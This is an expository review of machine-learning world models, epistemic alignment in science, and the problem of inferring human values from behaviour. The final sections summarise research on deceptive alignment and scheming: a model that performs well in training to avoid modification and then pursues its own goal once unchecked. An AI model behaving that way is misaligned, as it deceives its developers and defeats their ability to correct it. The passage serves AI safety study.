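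Video generators have a harder task because they must produce motion rather than judge it. Garrido and colleagues cite *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) as evidence that generators capture physics incompletely. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reaches a similar conclusion. In generated videos, objects usually fall and liquids usually flow, but nothing in the generators enforces the laws of physics.

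Realistic clips of everyday scenes are weak evidence that a video generator has learned a physical law. An object dropped from 1.25 metres takes about half a second to land on Earth and about 0.8 seconds on Mars. A generator could get the first case right by reproducing how quickly things usually fall in its training videos, but the second would require it to apply a law of gravity to motion absent from those videos. *World Models* treats it as an open question whether a system can learn how the world works from watching videos alone or must also act on the world. Garrido and colleagues suggest this possible need for action as an explanation for V-JEPA's difficulty with collisions.

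### A transformer trained on orbits

Planetary orbits allow a cleaner test, because researchers know the law exactly and control all the training data. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets. They recorded the positions of the sun and planets every week in half of the systems and every six months in the other half. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, so that a transformer could predict the next bin as a language model predicts the next word. The transformer had 109 million parameters, and the training set contained 20 billion tokens, the units it reads.

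The network's predictions accounted for nearly all the variation in new orbits (an R² above 0.9999). That figure is not very informative by itself, because planets move smoothly and even a crude forecast can be close. For the next position, the network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

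Vafa and colleagues developed an inductive bias probe to find out whether the network had learned more than how to predict orbits. The probe tests for a world model, which is an internal representation of the states and rules that generate the data. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's state consists of its relative position, its relative velocity and the masses. A network that represents orbits in these terms should also use them when it learns a new task from a few examples.

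A simpler case from the same paper shows how the probe works. An agent starts at the first of five positions on a line and can move left, move right or stay. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at the second position. After pretraining a network to predict the next move, the researchers carried out four steps:

1. Assign each position a 0 or a 1 at random.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 sequences labelled with the value of their final position.
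3. Record the copy's predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random assignments, 100 times in all.

A network that tracks position will always give the same answer for two sequences that end in the same place. Its answers will often differ for sequences that end in different places, since the researchers assigned the values independently. The probe scores each property on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The transformer scored only 0.48 for treating equal positions alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart, although its most probable move was always legal. An LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92, so the weakness depends partly on the architecture.

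The orbit version works the same way but uses continuous quantities. Vafa and colleagues created 100 small datasets whose output was a weighted sum of the Newtonian quantities, and fine-tuned a copy of the orbit network on each. They compared the copies with an oracle, a simple model that received the true state. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

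The board game Othello gives a clearer example of what the model had learned instead. Networks trained on game records chose legal moves more than 99% of the time, but often reconstructed the board incorrectly. The incorrect boards frequently allowed the same legal moves as the true ones. The networks didn't need to distinguish between such boards to predict the next move, much as one doesn't need to know a ball's mass to predict its fall.

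Pretraining can be useful even when a network scores poorly on the probe. Pretraining on Othello games barely changed the transformer's score for treating equal boards alike and lowered its score for telling boards apart. Yet when Vafa and colleagues trained it to predict which player had more pieces, it was 96% accurate, compared with 75% for a network that had not been pretrained. The pretrained network had learned something useful about the board, even if it did not organise its predictions around the complete position. Across architectures, networks that scored better on the probe also tended to do better on new tasks like this.

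### Five formulas for gravity

The force test supports the same conclusion. By Newton's law, the force between the sun and a planet is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the orbit network to output this force for about 10,000 solar systems. A planet's mass barely affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the orbit alone does not determine the force. The researchers supplied the missing information by including two force values from each test system in the training data. Within a system, only the distance varied.

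They next used symbolic regression to find a formula for the fine-tuned network's predictions in each of five samples, which they called galaxies. The same network made all the predictions.

| Sample | Formula for the force (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |
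| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |

Three of the five formulas don't depend on distance. But the network was probably not computing any of the five. Symbolic regression returns the best formula it can find even when no short formula fits well, so such different results suggest that the predictions followed no consistent law. As a check on the method, the researchers applied the same procedure to the oracle's predictions and recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

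Vafa and colleagues also tried an easier version with only two bodies of similar mass, whose motions reveal more about their masses. The resulting formula made the force proportional to m₁/exp(r), which correctly weakens with distance but is still wrong. In a small separate test, they gave three language models from 2025 the positions of a planet and ten force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the predictions for the remaining values were poor. This is weak evidence about current systems, both because of that omission and because language models have improved a great deal since then.

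### From ellipses to forces

Liu and colleagues replied in February 2026 that the failure came from specific design choices, starting with the bins. The orbit network represented each bin by its own list of 768 numbers. These were random at first, so neighbouring bins were as unrelated as distant ones, and the network had to learn from the data which bins were close together.

Liu and colleagues tested how well the network released by Vafa and colleagues had learned a map of space. They used a linear probe, which finds the weighted sum of a network's internal numbers that best matches a known quantity. The best sum accounted for only 86% of the variation in the true coordinates, and a circular orbit passed through this internal map broke up into four blurred clusters. Such a poor map would make it hard for the network to calculate a distance, and therefore a force. In a simpler experiment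 with waves, the map improved with more data and worsened with more bins. According to their fitted curve, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

Liu and colleagues first gave the network continuous coordinates, which made the map unnecessary. But the forecasts became unstable. Each prediction became part of the input for the next, so small errors grew until some planets crashed into the sun or flew off to infinity. They therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from such errors. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than bins at every training set size they tried. Without noise, bins could give better forecasts on large datasets, which may explain why Vafa and colleagues found that bins worked better.

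These changes improved the forecasts but did not produce Newton's law. The third change was to limit how far back the network could look. Newton's law needs only two past positions, because for a short time step:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the effect of gravity. A network that sees only two positions can therefore predict the next one by calculating the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that sees 100 positions can instead work out which ellipse the planet is following and continue along it. Linear probes found the following shares of the variation (R²) in each kind of quantity:

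| Past positions available | Force | Size and shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The difference between 0.9 and 0.999 is larger than it looks, because the unexplained share falls from 10% to 0.1%.

The formula above also suggests why the networks with longer contexts made more accurate forecasts. At a distance of 1 in the units Liu and colleagues used, gravity produces an acceleration of 1, and the time step is 0.2, so the last term, which is the effect of gravity, is 0.04. If each recorded position is typically wrong by 0.01, the combined error in the first two terms is about 0.022, more than half the effect of gravity. An ellipse fitted to 100 positions averages out most of this noise. Someone who chose the context length by testing forecasts on similar orbits would therefore have chosen the longer one and ended up with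 a network that fits ellipses, so the preference for the Newtonian account had to come from the researchers.

### Limits of the orbit experiments

Both studies used small simulated worlds. Liu and colleagues simplified theirs further, with a single planet, a single time step and a sun of fixed mass. A network trained on these orbits could therefore learn how gravity changes with distance, but not how it depends on the sun's mass.

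Vafa and colleagues tested how a network behaves after learning a new task, while Liu and colleagues tested whether a quantity can be read from a network's activations. A quantity may be present there without influencing what the network does on other tasks, which is one reason Vafa and colleagues prefer to test behaviour. The short-context network may also pass the fine-tuning test on forces, but a linear probe can't show that.

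Both methods require the researcher to know what to look for. The inductive bias probe needs a proposed world model, and the linear probe needs a list of quantities such as force. This works for planets because Newton already found the law. For a system whose laws are unknown, a negative result could mean that the network learned no law or that it learned one nobody thought to test. Liu and colleagues suggest that symbolic regression could search a network's internal numbers automatically, but they regard extracting laws from large models this way as an open challenge.

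The limit of two positions raises a similar difficulty, because Liu and colleagues chose it knowing that Newton's equation needs exactly two. They describe locality in time as a minimal assumption, and it is much weaker than building Newton's second and third laws into the network, as Lemos and colleagues did. But some systems need a longer history. The force in a piece of memory foam, for instance, depends on how the foam was compressed over the previous seconds, so a network with two positions would miss part of the cause.

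A researcher who doesn't know the law could train networks with several context lengths and compare them on motion unlike the training data. For example, a comet fast enough to escape the sun follows a hyperbola instead of an ellipse but obeys the same law of gravity. A network that continues ellipses should fail on such a path, while one that calculates forces could still succeed, at least at distances covered in training. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks that learn mechanisms will generalise better in this way.

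## When the encoded value is not what the research needs

Researchers should choose between giving an orbit network many past positions or only two based on whether they want to predict orbits or explain them. Training can successfully minimize the loss and still not produce what the researcher wanted. Boge's epistemic alignment problem concerns such failures.

### Final and instrumental values

Boge borrows the distinction between final and instrumental value from epistemology. Something has final epistemic value if people sometimes want it for its own sake, and instrumental value if it only helps them get some other epistemic good. His candidates for final values in science are truth, knowledge and understanding, and he counts simplicity, scope and accurate predictions as instrumental. Boge agrees with Norton that simplicity is only a means, but he still calls it a value.

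Pursuing an instrumental value, such as simplicity, makes achieving a final value, such as understanding, more likely without guaranteeing it. People usually find a simple theory easier to understand, but Boge thinks the complicated Standard Model of particle physics has improved our understanding of reality more than Newton's simpler laws did.

The final value that matters most depends on the project. A team looking for a promising hypothesis can stop when it has one that is probably true, while a team looking for new phenomena can stop when it has firmly established one, which counts as knowledge. A machine learning system is epistemically aligned if its objective matches the final value that matters most in the project.

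Boge distinguishes two kinds of misalignment between the encoded value and what the research needs. In conscious misalignment (level one), researchers knowingly train for an instrumental value, such as predictive accuracy, although the project calls for something else. In inadvertent misalignment (level two), they wrongly believe that the objective serves their aim. He argues that only the inadvertent kind should really worry us.

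### What AlphaFold 2's loss leaves out

Boge's example of conscious misalignment is AlphaFold 2. Biologists usually divide the protein folding problem into three questions: which forces determine the folded shape, how a protein reaches that shape so quickly, and how to predict the shape from the amino acid sequence. AlphaFold 2 answers only the third question.

The first part of the network, the evoformer, compares the sequences of related proteins. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one requires a matching change at the other. The evoformer uses such patterns to build a map of how the positions relate, and a second part turns the map into a three-dimensional structure. The main term in the loss is the average distance between the predicted and true positions of the atoms, after aligning the two structures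 in many ways. The other terms also concern geometry or the evolutionary data. A network that got every final shape right would therefore have a very low loss even if nothing inside it corresponded to a force or a step in the folding process.

Boge gives three reasons not to be too troubled by this. First, AlphaFold 2 has produced a great deal of knowledge about protein structures, even if the field wanted understanding. Second, predicting structures is a legitimate project in its own right, and the loss function suits it well. Third, the network may have learned some of the physics anyway.

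The evidence for the last point comes from a 2022 experiment by Roney and Ovchinnikov, who gave AlphaFold 2 a single sequence, with no related sequences to compare, and a decoy, a candidate structure that might be right or wrong. The network's confidence closely tracked how near the decoy was to the real structure. Roney and Ovchinnikov concluded that the network had learned an energy function, a score that is best near the real structure and indicates how likely the protein is to take a given shape. According to *Protein Language Models and Structure Prediction* (2022), this view holds that AlphaFold 2 uses the evolutionary data to find a low-energy shape.

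The experiment shows that the network can recognise a good structure, but it is weaker evidence that the network has learned about forces. An engineer who has seen thousands of bridges may notice a badly proportioned one without calculating any loads. Even a correct energy function would not explain how a protein finds its shape so quickly. Boge accepts that the function could be very hard to extract and would still fall short of a mechanism. The interpretation is also disputed. *Match and Correct* (2026), a study of the evoformer, cites Roney and Ovchinnikov's paper alongside another from 2022, *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, by Outeiral, Nissley and Deane.

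### An anomaly detector that measured complexity

Particle physics provides an example of inadvertent misalignment. *Searching for New Physics with Deep Autoencoders* (2018) noted that hundreds of searches at the Large Hadron Collider had found no definitive evidence of physics beyond the Standard Model. It proposed a search that relies less on theorists' ideas of what to look for.

An autoencoder is a network trained to compress its input through a narrow middle layer and then rebuild it. If it trains only on ordinary collisions, it should learn a compact description that works only for those, so a badly rebuilt image would be a sign of something new. This applies parsimony, on the assumption that only familiar events have short descriptions.

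Physicists tested the idea on images of jets, which are narrow sprays of particles. Jets from light quarks and gluons were the ordinary data, and jets from top quarks stood in for the unknown physics. Finke, Krämer and colleagues (2021), in *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics*, reproduced the promising results with a network that compressed 1,600 pixels into 32 numbers, then swapped the roles of the two kinds of jet. A detector of unfamiliar events should work whichever kind of jet it is trained on, but the network trained on top jets did worse than chance at flagging ordinary ones. Their published scores imply that, given one anomalous and one normal jet, the original network had the larger error on the anomaly about 92% of the time, compared with about 37% for the network trained on top jets.

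The loss, which was the average squared error per pixel, was partly the cause. Suppose one pixel has a brightness of 0.5 and ten others have 0.05 each, so the ten together are as bright as the one. Leaving out the bright pixel adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the total squared error, but leaving out all ten dim pixels adds only 10 × 0.05² = 0.025. Training therefore concentrates on the brightest pixels.

Finke and colleagues followed this process on a top jet. After one pass through the training data, the network could reproduce only the average jet. After about 25 passes, it reproduced the brightest pixels so well that the dim ones accounted for most of the remaining error. But it kept improving the bright pixels, probably because learning the dim ones would at first have made the bright ones less accurate. After about 100 passes, the four brightest pixels were very accurate, most of the others were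 still missing, and further training changed little.

A network like this accurately reproduces any image with only a few bright pixels, including kinds it has never seen. If it can reproduce only the four brightest pixels, it makes no error on a jet that has four. On a jet of twenty pixels with a brightness of 0.05 each, its total squared error is 16 × 0.05² = 0.04. Ordinary jets concentrate their brightness near the centre, while top jets usually have three clusters. The error therefore largely measured how complicated a jet was. In the original test the anomalies happened to be the complicated jets, so the network appeared to detect novelty.

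Finke and colleagues warn against assuming that new physics will look more complicated than known physics. Some theories of dark matter predict jets that this detector could not flag, so a search that found nothing would not show that such jets are absent.

They tried two fixes. The first was a new loss that blurs both images before comparing them, so a pixel in nearly the right place gets partial credit. The second kept the squared error but first took the fourth root of every brightness, which reduces a tenfold difference between two pixels to 1.8-fold. The table gives the approximate share of pairs in which the anomaly had the larger error, again calculated from their scores.

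| Version | Trained on ordinary jets | Trained on top jets |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 37% |
| Blurred loss | 93% | 49% |
| Fourth root of brightness | 75% | 69% |

On its own, the new loss only brought the swapped network up to chance. Taking the fourth root made the method work moderately well in both directions but weakened the original detector. Most of the improvement after the swap also came from a link between the error and the number of nonzero pixels. A trivial rule that flags jets with few such pixels did at least as well.

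Boge traces the failure to the squared error, but using reconstruction to find anomalies is also a problem. A perfect autoencoder would rebuild every image exactly, including the anomalies, and so would flag nothing. The physicists needed a network that rebuilt familiar jets well and others badly, but the loss measured only the first. Work on the method has continued, and *NAE, Statistically* (2026) cites several later papers on a variant called the normalized autoencoder, including one from CMS, a large experiment at the collider.

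### Whether conscious misalignment is harmless

Boge thinks inadvertent misalignment is worse because it can look like success and mislead researchers for years. The autoencoder example supports his view, since more tests on top jets would only have confirmed that the detector worked. By contrast, anyone who reads AlphaFold 2's loss function can see that it contains no forces.

A field can drift away from its original aim even when every team makes a reasonable and well-informed choice. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, discusses cancer genomics, where molecular biologists traditionally want to explain a disease by showing how its parts interact. Machine learning models tend to perform better with more variables, but a model with a great many variables is practically impossible to turn into such an explanation. It can still usefully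 sort tumours into types. Ratti argues that adopting these models therefore leads biologists to put prediction and classification ahead of explanation. Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment*, cite an analysis which found that adopting AI narrows a field's attention to problems where AI makes measurable progress.

Whether misalignment is conscious also depends on who is using the model. The developers may know what a loss leaves out while later users do not. Vafa and colleagues' planetary transformer, for example, would be inadvertently misaligned only for someone who took its accurate forecasts as a sign that it had found Newton's law. Later users can also know more than the developers did. Now that physicists know about the autoencoder's bias, they can deliberately use it to search for complicated jets, and Finke and colleagues accept that it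 suits this purpose.

Boge is right that inadvertent misalignment is harder to detect, but his claim that only this kind should worry us is too strong, because conscious misalignment is also harmful unless someone else does the work that the objective leaves out.

### Training a model to follow scientific norms

Thais and colleagues propose a new field, scientific alignment, to make AI systems serve the aims of science. In fundamental science, they argue, the main aim is human understanding. Part of the proposal concerns institutions such as peer review and the training of young scientists. The technical part asks developers to design and evaluate systems according to five norms:

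- Traceability: a chain of reasoning connects each claim to evidence and earlier knowledge.
- Coherence: the system doesn't contradict itself, and its results either fit established knowledge or openly note the conflict.
- Verifiability: people can check the results against nature and against what they already know.
- Calibration: the system's stated uncertainty is accurate.
- Intelligibility: scientists can find out what drives a result, how it would change with different inputs and where it stops applying.

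The list by Thais and colleagues draws on Kuhn and other philosophers but does not include simplicity. Presumably simplicity matters to them only where it makes a result easier to understand.

One worry is that, without explicit norms, developers will optimise whatever they can easily measure. GNoME, Google DeepMind's system for discovering materials, has been cited as an example. It searches for crystals that should be stable in theory, but materials scientists have complained that most of the crystals it proposes are impossible to make or have no use.

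One proposal is a scientific constitution. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and developers train it on the results. A scientific principle might be that "conclusions should be traceable to evidence and reasoning". Outsiders can read and dispute such principles much more easily than preferences implicit in thousands of human ratings.

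The other main proposal is to reward each step of the reasoning as well as the final answer. Suppose a model has to calculate how far an object falls in 2 seconds, with gravity at 10 metres per second squared. The correct calculation is ½ × 10 × 2² = 20 metres, but a model that leaves out both the half and the square also gets 10 × 2 = 20 metres. If only the answer is rewarded, both calculations get the same reward, although the faulty one would give 30 metres instead of 45 for a fall of 3 seconds. A process reward model, which scores the individual steps, could penalise the mistake even when the final answer is correct.

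Someone still has to judge the steps. Software can often check a proof or a computer program, but it is much harder to check whether a scientific argument handles uncertainty properly or confuses correlation with cause. Thais and colleagues suggest using simulators, expert annotators and perhaps comments from peer review. Both proposals also work best for systems that reason in words, and offer little for a model like AlphaFold 2, which outputs the positions of atoms without an argument.

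One of the three objections Thais and colleagues answer is that sufficiently capable AI scientists would make human scientists unnecessary. They reply that a machine which gives correct answers without helping people to understand is not doing science, just as a calculator does not replace mathematics. This reply depends partly on how science is defined, and a patient would still happily take a drug that such a machine had found. They also reply that without human scientists, nobody could tell when the machine was wrong, which is a stronger argument.

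Another objection is that general AI alignment, which aims to make systems robust, interpretable, controllable and ethical, will be enough. The reply is that general principles don't settle what counts as an explanation or a meaningful finding in a particular field. The last objection is that scientists could build a narrow tool for each task, but they would still need standards for judging it, and a narrow tool can pass the wrong test, as the autoencoder did.

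Thais and colleagues themselves raise the harder question of whether a constitution would improve a model's reasoning or produce only "surface compliance". Their paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiments that could answer this. The answer is likely to differ between norms.

Calibration is fairly easy to test. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 claims and only 60 turn out to be true, it is overconfident, even if its writing sounds modest. But a model could pass this test by giving every claim the same confidence, equal to its average success rate, which would not help anyone tell the true claims from the false ones.

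Traceability is much harder to test. A grader who sees only the written reasoning can reward only text that reads like sound reasoning, and the model may have reached its answer another way. Finke and colleagues' swap suggests a better test, in which researchers change the conditions so that following the norm and imitating it lead to different results. For example, if a model's written reasoning bases its conclusion on a certain measurement, researchers can alter the measurement and see whether the conclusion changes.

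Researchers can also look inside the model. Thais and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fear and others, who found representations of recognisable physical concepts in physics foundation models. By manipulating these representations, Fear and colleagues could add or remove physical features in a simulation. This is better evidence than a written explanation, because it shows that the representation affects the output.

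### Whether choosing a bias imports social values

Boge, like Thais and colleagues, assumes that one can discuss epistemic values separately from moral and political ones. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson disputes this. Johnson starts from underdetermination, which forces every learner to make assumptions. The traditional view is that these assumptions should come only from a list of epistemic values like Kuhn's. Johnson argues that nobody can keep such a list free of social values.

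Kuhn's list of scientific values includes consistency with accepted theories. But if the accepted theories in a field have ignored gender, a preference for consistency helps keep it hidden, while a preference for novelty would help expose it. Johnson, following the philosopher Helen Longino, concludes that choosing between the two involves a political judgment.

Johnson also argues that social values can be part of an epistemic value's content. Regulators approved a sleeping drug after trials that did not account for metabolic differences between men and women, and women took doses that were too high. Treating one metabolism as typical of everybody is a simplifying assumption, but she points out that choosing the male metabolism reflects men's privileged position.

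Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, a draft from December 2025, replies that underdetermination alone doesn't establish this. Underdetermination shows that a learner needs assumptions, but these can simply be beliefs about the subject. A chemist who examines one sample of a salt may infer that all samples have the same crystal form, because she believes each crystalline substance has a single characteristic form.

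Johnson could ask what justifies that belief in turn. Sterkenburg answers that if we demand an ultimate justification for induction, as David Hume did, we may find none, but social values cannot provide one either. He gives a similar reply to the philosopher Ravit Dotan, who argues from the no-free-lunch theorems that accuracy cannot select a hypothesis without further assumptions. She concludes that other epistemic values need a justification that doesn't appeal to accuracy, and that social values are natural candidates to provide it. Sterkenburg objects that engineers can choose assumptions because they expect those assumptions to yield accurate predictions for the problem at hand.

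Sterkenburg nevertheless agrees that people design real algorithms partly for reasons that aren't epistemic. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues built a network to read handwritten postcodes. They used a convolutional design because of what they knew about shapes, which is an epistemic reason. But they trained it on squared error instead of the number of misread digits, because the training algorithm requires a loss that changes smoothly. They also made other choices, such as the initial weights, partly for convenience. Sterkenburg leaves open whether such practical reasons belong with social and ethical values.

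The disagreement depends partly on what "value-laden" means. Sterkenburg asks about the reasons for a choice. Nyrup (2022), in *The Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning*, calls a decision value-laden if someone could reasonably have chosen differently and the options differ in their possible effects on things people care about, whatever the designer's reasons. By this definition, an engineer who picks a loss function purely for convenience can still make a value-laden choice.

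Sterkenburg's reply works well for rotational symmetry in a model of molecules, where the assumption is based on a fact about physics. It also applies to part of the sleeping drug case, because the assumption about metabolism was false and concern for accuracy alone was reason to check it. But accuracy does not determine how much checking is enough. Johnson's other main argument, which Sterkenburg sets aside, is that this depends on how much harm mistakes would cause. A program that detects people must be far more reliable in a self-driving car than in an office light switch. An engineer who prefers a simple model of drug doses likewise has to decide how much error is acceptable, and for which patients.

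## Whether a preference for simplicity can identify human values

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that an AI system cannot learn what people want just by looking for the simplest set of values that explains their behaviour, however much behaviour it observes. If this method worked, nobody would have to write human values down. It resembles the way a physicist who prefers simple laws can learn a great deal about nature from observation.

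### Two unknowns behind every choice

In reinforcement learning, a developer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and the system learns to behave in ways that score well. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from a person's behaviour. With a reward function that represents what the person is trying to achieve, a system can do better than the person and adapt to new situations, which it could not do by only copying them.

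People make mistakes, though, and many of those mistakes are systematic. Behaviour therefore depends on two unknowns, the reward function and what Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner. The planner is whatever turns a person's wants into actions, including all of the person's biases:

behaviour = planner(reward)

Suppose a woman called Ana always takes cake when a café offers cake or fruit. At least three pairs of planner and reward predict this:

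| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Cake |
| Indifferent: takes cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Cake |

A helpful system would bring Ana cake if the first pair is correct and fruit if the second is. If the third is correct, it doesn't matter which the system brings. The first pair looks sensible, but applied to everything Ana does, it implies that she never makes a mistake, so if she misses a train, she must have wanted to. A friend might offer a fourth explanation, that Ana wants to eat fruit but can't resist cake when she sees it.

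Watching Ana in more situations would not help identify her values. If she also takes tea over coffee, each pair of planner and reward function can be extended to cover that choice. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and they show that every reward function is still possible, because a planner can ignore the reward function and still produce the person's actual behaviour.

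This ignorance can lead to bad choices. Suppose the snack Ana wants is worth one point more to her than the other. A system that always brings cake could lose that point every time, while one that tosses a coin loses half a point on average. No strategy can guarantee a smaller average loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general theorem of this kind, by Everitt and colleagues, to human preferences. Whatever the system does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

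### Why the shortest explanation is not the right one

A preference for simplicity usually overcomes this kind of ambiguity. It is how a learner could choose the function x over a cubic that fitted the same three observations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by description length, and their argument that it fails here has three steps:

1. A computer can work out the behaviour from any pair by applying the planner to the reward, which takes one short instruction. So no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
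2. A computer can also build each of the three pairs in the table from a description of the behaviour. For the first pair, the instruction is to give a reward of 1 to whatever action the person takes and 0 to every other action, and then to pick the action with the highest reward.
3. The three pairs are therefore only slightly longer than the description of the behaviour, and no other pair can be much shorter than they are.

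If describing Ana's behaviour takes a billion bits and each of these instructions takes 50, every pair needs at least 999,999,950 bits, and each of the three pairs needs at most 1,000,000,050. The correct pair can therefore be at most 100 bits shorter than any of those three.

In Solomonoff's prior, every extra bit halves the weight, so a difference of even 100 bits would be decisive. The proof therefore leaves open the possibility that the correct pair is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is very unlikely, because the correct pair must specify how far each of Ana's choices departs from what she really wants, and her behaviour doesn't contain that information. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner that treats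 this effect as a bias has to include its size for each product.

People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice between certain gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. This disagreement may add little to the length of a description of Ana, since choosing among a thousand equally reasonable accounts of her takes only about 10 bits. Specifying the sizes of all her biases would take far more.

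Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture. They point out that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule that infers preferences from behaviour, without success. The conjecture is related to a broader claim, often called the complexity of value, that people's values involve too many separate concerns and exceptions for any short formula to capture. Both claims are plausible but unproven.

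A second result does not depend on the conjecture. Whatever the correct pair is, reversing both parts gives a pair in which the person wants the opposite and pursues it in the opposite way. This reversed pair predicts exactly the same behaviour and takes only two extra minus signs to write down. If those take 10 bits, the correct pair has about a thousand times the weight of the reversed one, but this advantage depends on the language. In a language whose basic command is to minimise, the reversed pair could be shorter, and a system could then conclude that people want the opposite of what they do want.

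Scientists rarely face a problem this serious. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up essay by one of the two researchers, compares general relativity with an alternative that makes identical predictions. Nobody could ever find out which theory is correct, but it wouldn't matter, because both would predict equally well. Two accounts of Ana's preferences can also make identical predictions about her, but a system will bring her different food depending on which account it acts on.

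### Which assumptions would help

To choose between the pairs, a system needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These are assumptions about people's rewards or planners that nobody can derive from behaviour alone. A common one is that people are noisily rational, so that they usually choose what is best for them but sometimes slip at random:

probability of an action ∝ e^(value of the action)

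If cake is worth 1 more than fruit to Ana, she will take it about 73% of the time, because e/(e + 1) is about 0.73. A system that records her taking cake 73% of the time can infer the difference of 1. The assumption rules out the anti-rational and indifferent planners. But if Ana wants fruit and gives in to temptation 73% of the time, the system will infer that she prefers cake, and further observations will only strengthen that conclusion.

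Other researchers have modelled particular biases, such as the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, and inferred them together with the person's preferences. This helps only with the biases they chose to model. A more flexible method, which Armstrong and Mindermann call promising, starts with a noisily rational planner and lets it adapt to fit a person who makes systematic errors.

The problem remains if the system asks Ana what she wants, because her answer is also behaviour it has to interpret. To rely on her answer, the system has to assume that people generally try to describe their wants accurately. That is sensible, but people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

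People often agree when they judge one another's wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they did not learn from observation. They treat the result as an instance of David Hume's point that facts about what is the case do not imply what ought to be. This also limits how far Norton's defence of simplicity applies to values. Scientists can test the facts that an appeal to simplicity stands in for, but a normative assumption is harder to test because the rival pairs all predict the same behaviour in every situation.

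The theorem concerns a single person. If Ana and her brother must share one dish from the same menu, knowing both their preferences perfectly would not determine what to order. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats the question of whose interests count as a separate source of misalignment, alongside badly specified objectives and people's inability to check what a system is doing.

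### Learning human values from text

Language models may get the necessary assumptions from their training data, because people constantly write about what they want and where they went wrong. In a novel, Ana might regret ordering cake when she had meant to order fruit. A model that predicts such sentences well has to learn how people distinguish wants from mistakes, much as it learns grammar. The theorem still holds, but if developers choose to rely on the concepts in the text, the system no longer starts with simplicity alone.

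*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report written at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, offers a strong reply to the worry that human values are too complicated for a machine to learn. It estimates how much of a network a concept such as honesty might occupy. If a model has a trillion parameters, uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts, then each concept takes up at most about a million parameters on average, or a millionth of the network.

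A system can represent a value without acting on it. A fraudster may understand what honesty requires and use that understanding to seem honest. In a talk published in 2022, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes a model that fully understands what its developers want but doesn't care about it for its own sake. Pretraining may teach a network what people value, but whether it pursues those values depends on how later training uses that knowledge.

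### Which goals training favours

Training can teach a model the wrong goal even when the developers reward the right behaviour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Placing the coin elsewhere in about 2% of the training episodes was enough to fix the problem. The network that classified tiles by their digits rather than their objects made the same kind of mistake.

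Hubinger expects that varied training of this kind will eventually produce systems that understand exactly what their developers want. He worries about a system that understands this but has a different goal. It might collect every coin during training because poor performance would lead developers to modify it, then pursue its own goal once they could no longer stop it. Carlsmith calls this scheming, which he defines as performing well in training to gain power later. During training, a schemer behaves just like a system that wants the coins. Which one the developers get depends on the inductive bias of the training process.

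According to one argument, simplicity bias favours systems that scheme. An aligned system needs the particular goal its developers intended, which may be complicated. But almost any long-term goal gives a system a reason to scheme, so training could produce a huge range of such goals, and some of them are bound to be very simple.

Carlsmith objects that people who make this argument often don't say what they mean by simplicity, and he distinguishes three meanings:

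- The length of a program, in a language such as Python, that does what the network does.
- The number of parameters the network uses to do it.
- A high prior probability. In this sense, "the murderer is a man" is simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog".

The argument is circular under the third meaning, because its conclusion that schemers are likely is also a premise. Carlsmith mostly uses the second meaning, because parameters are a resource that training actually has to allocate.

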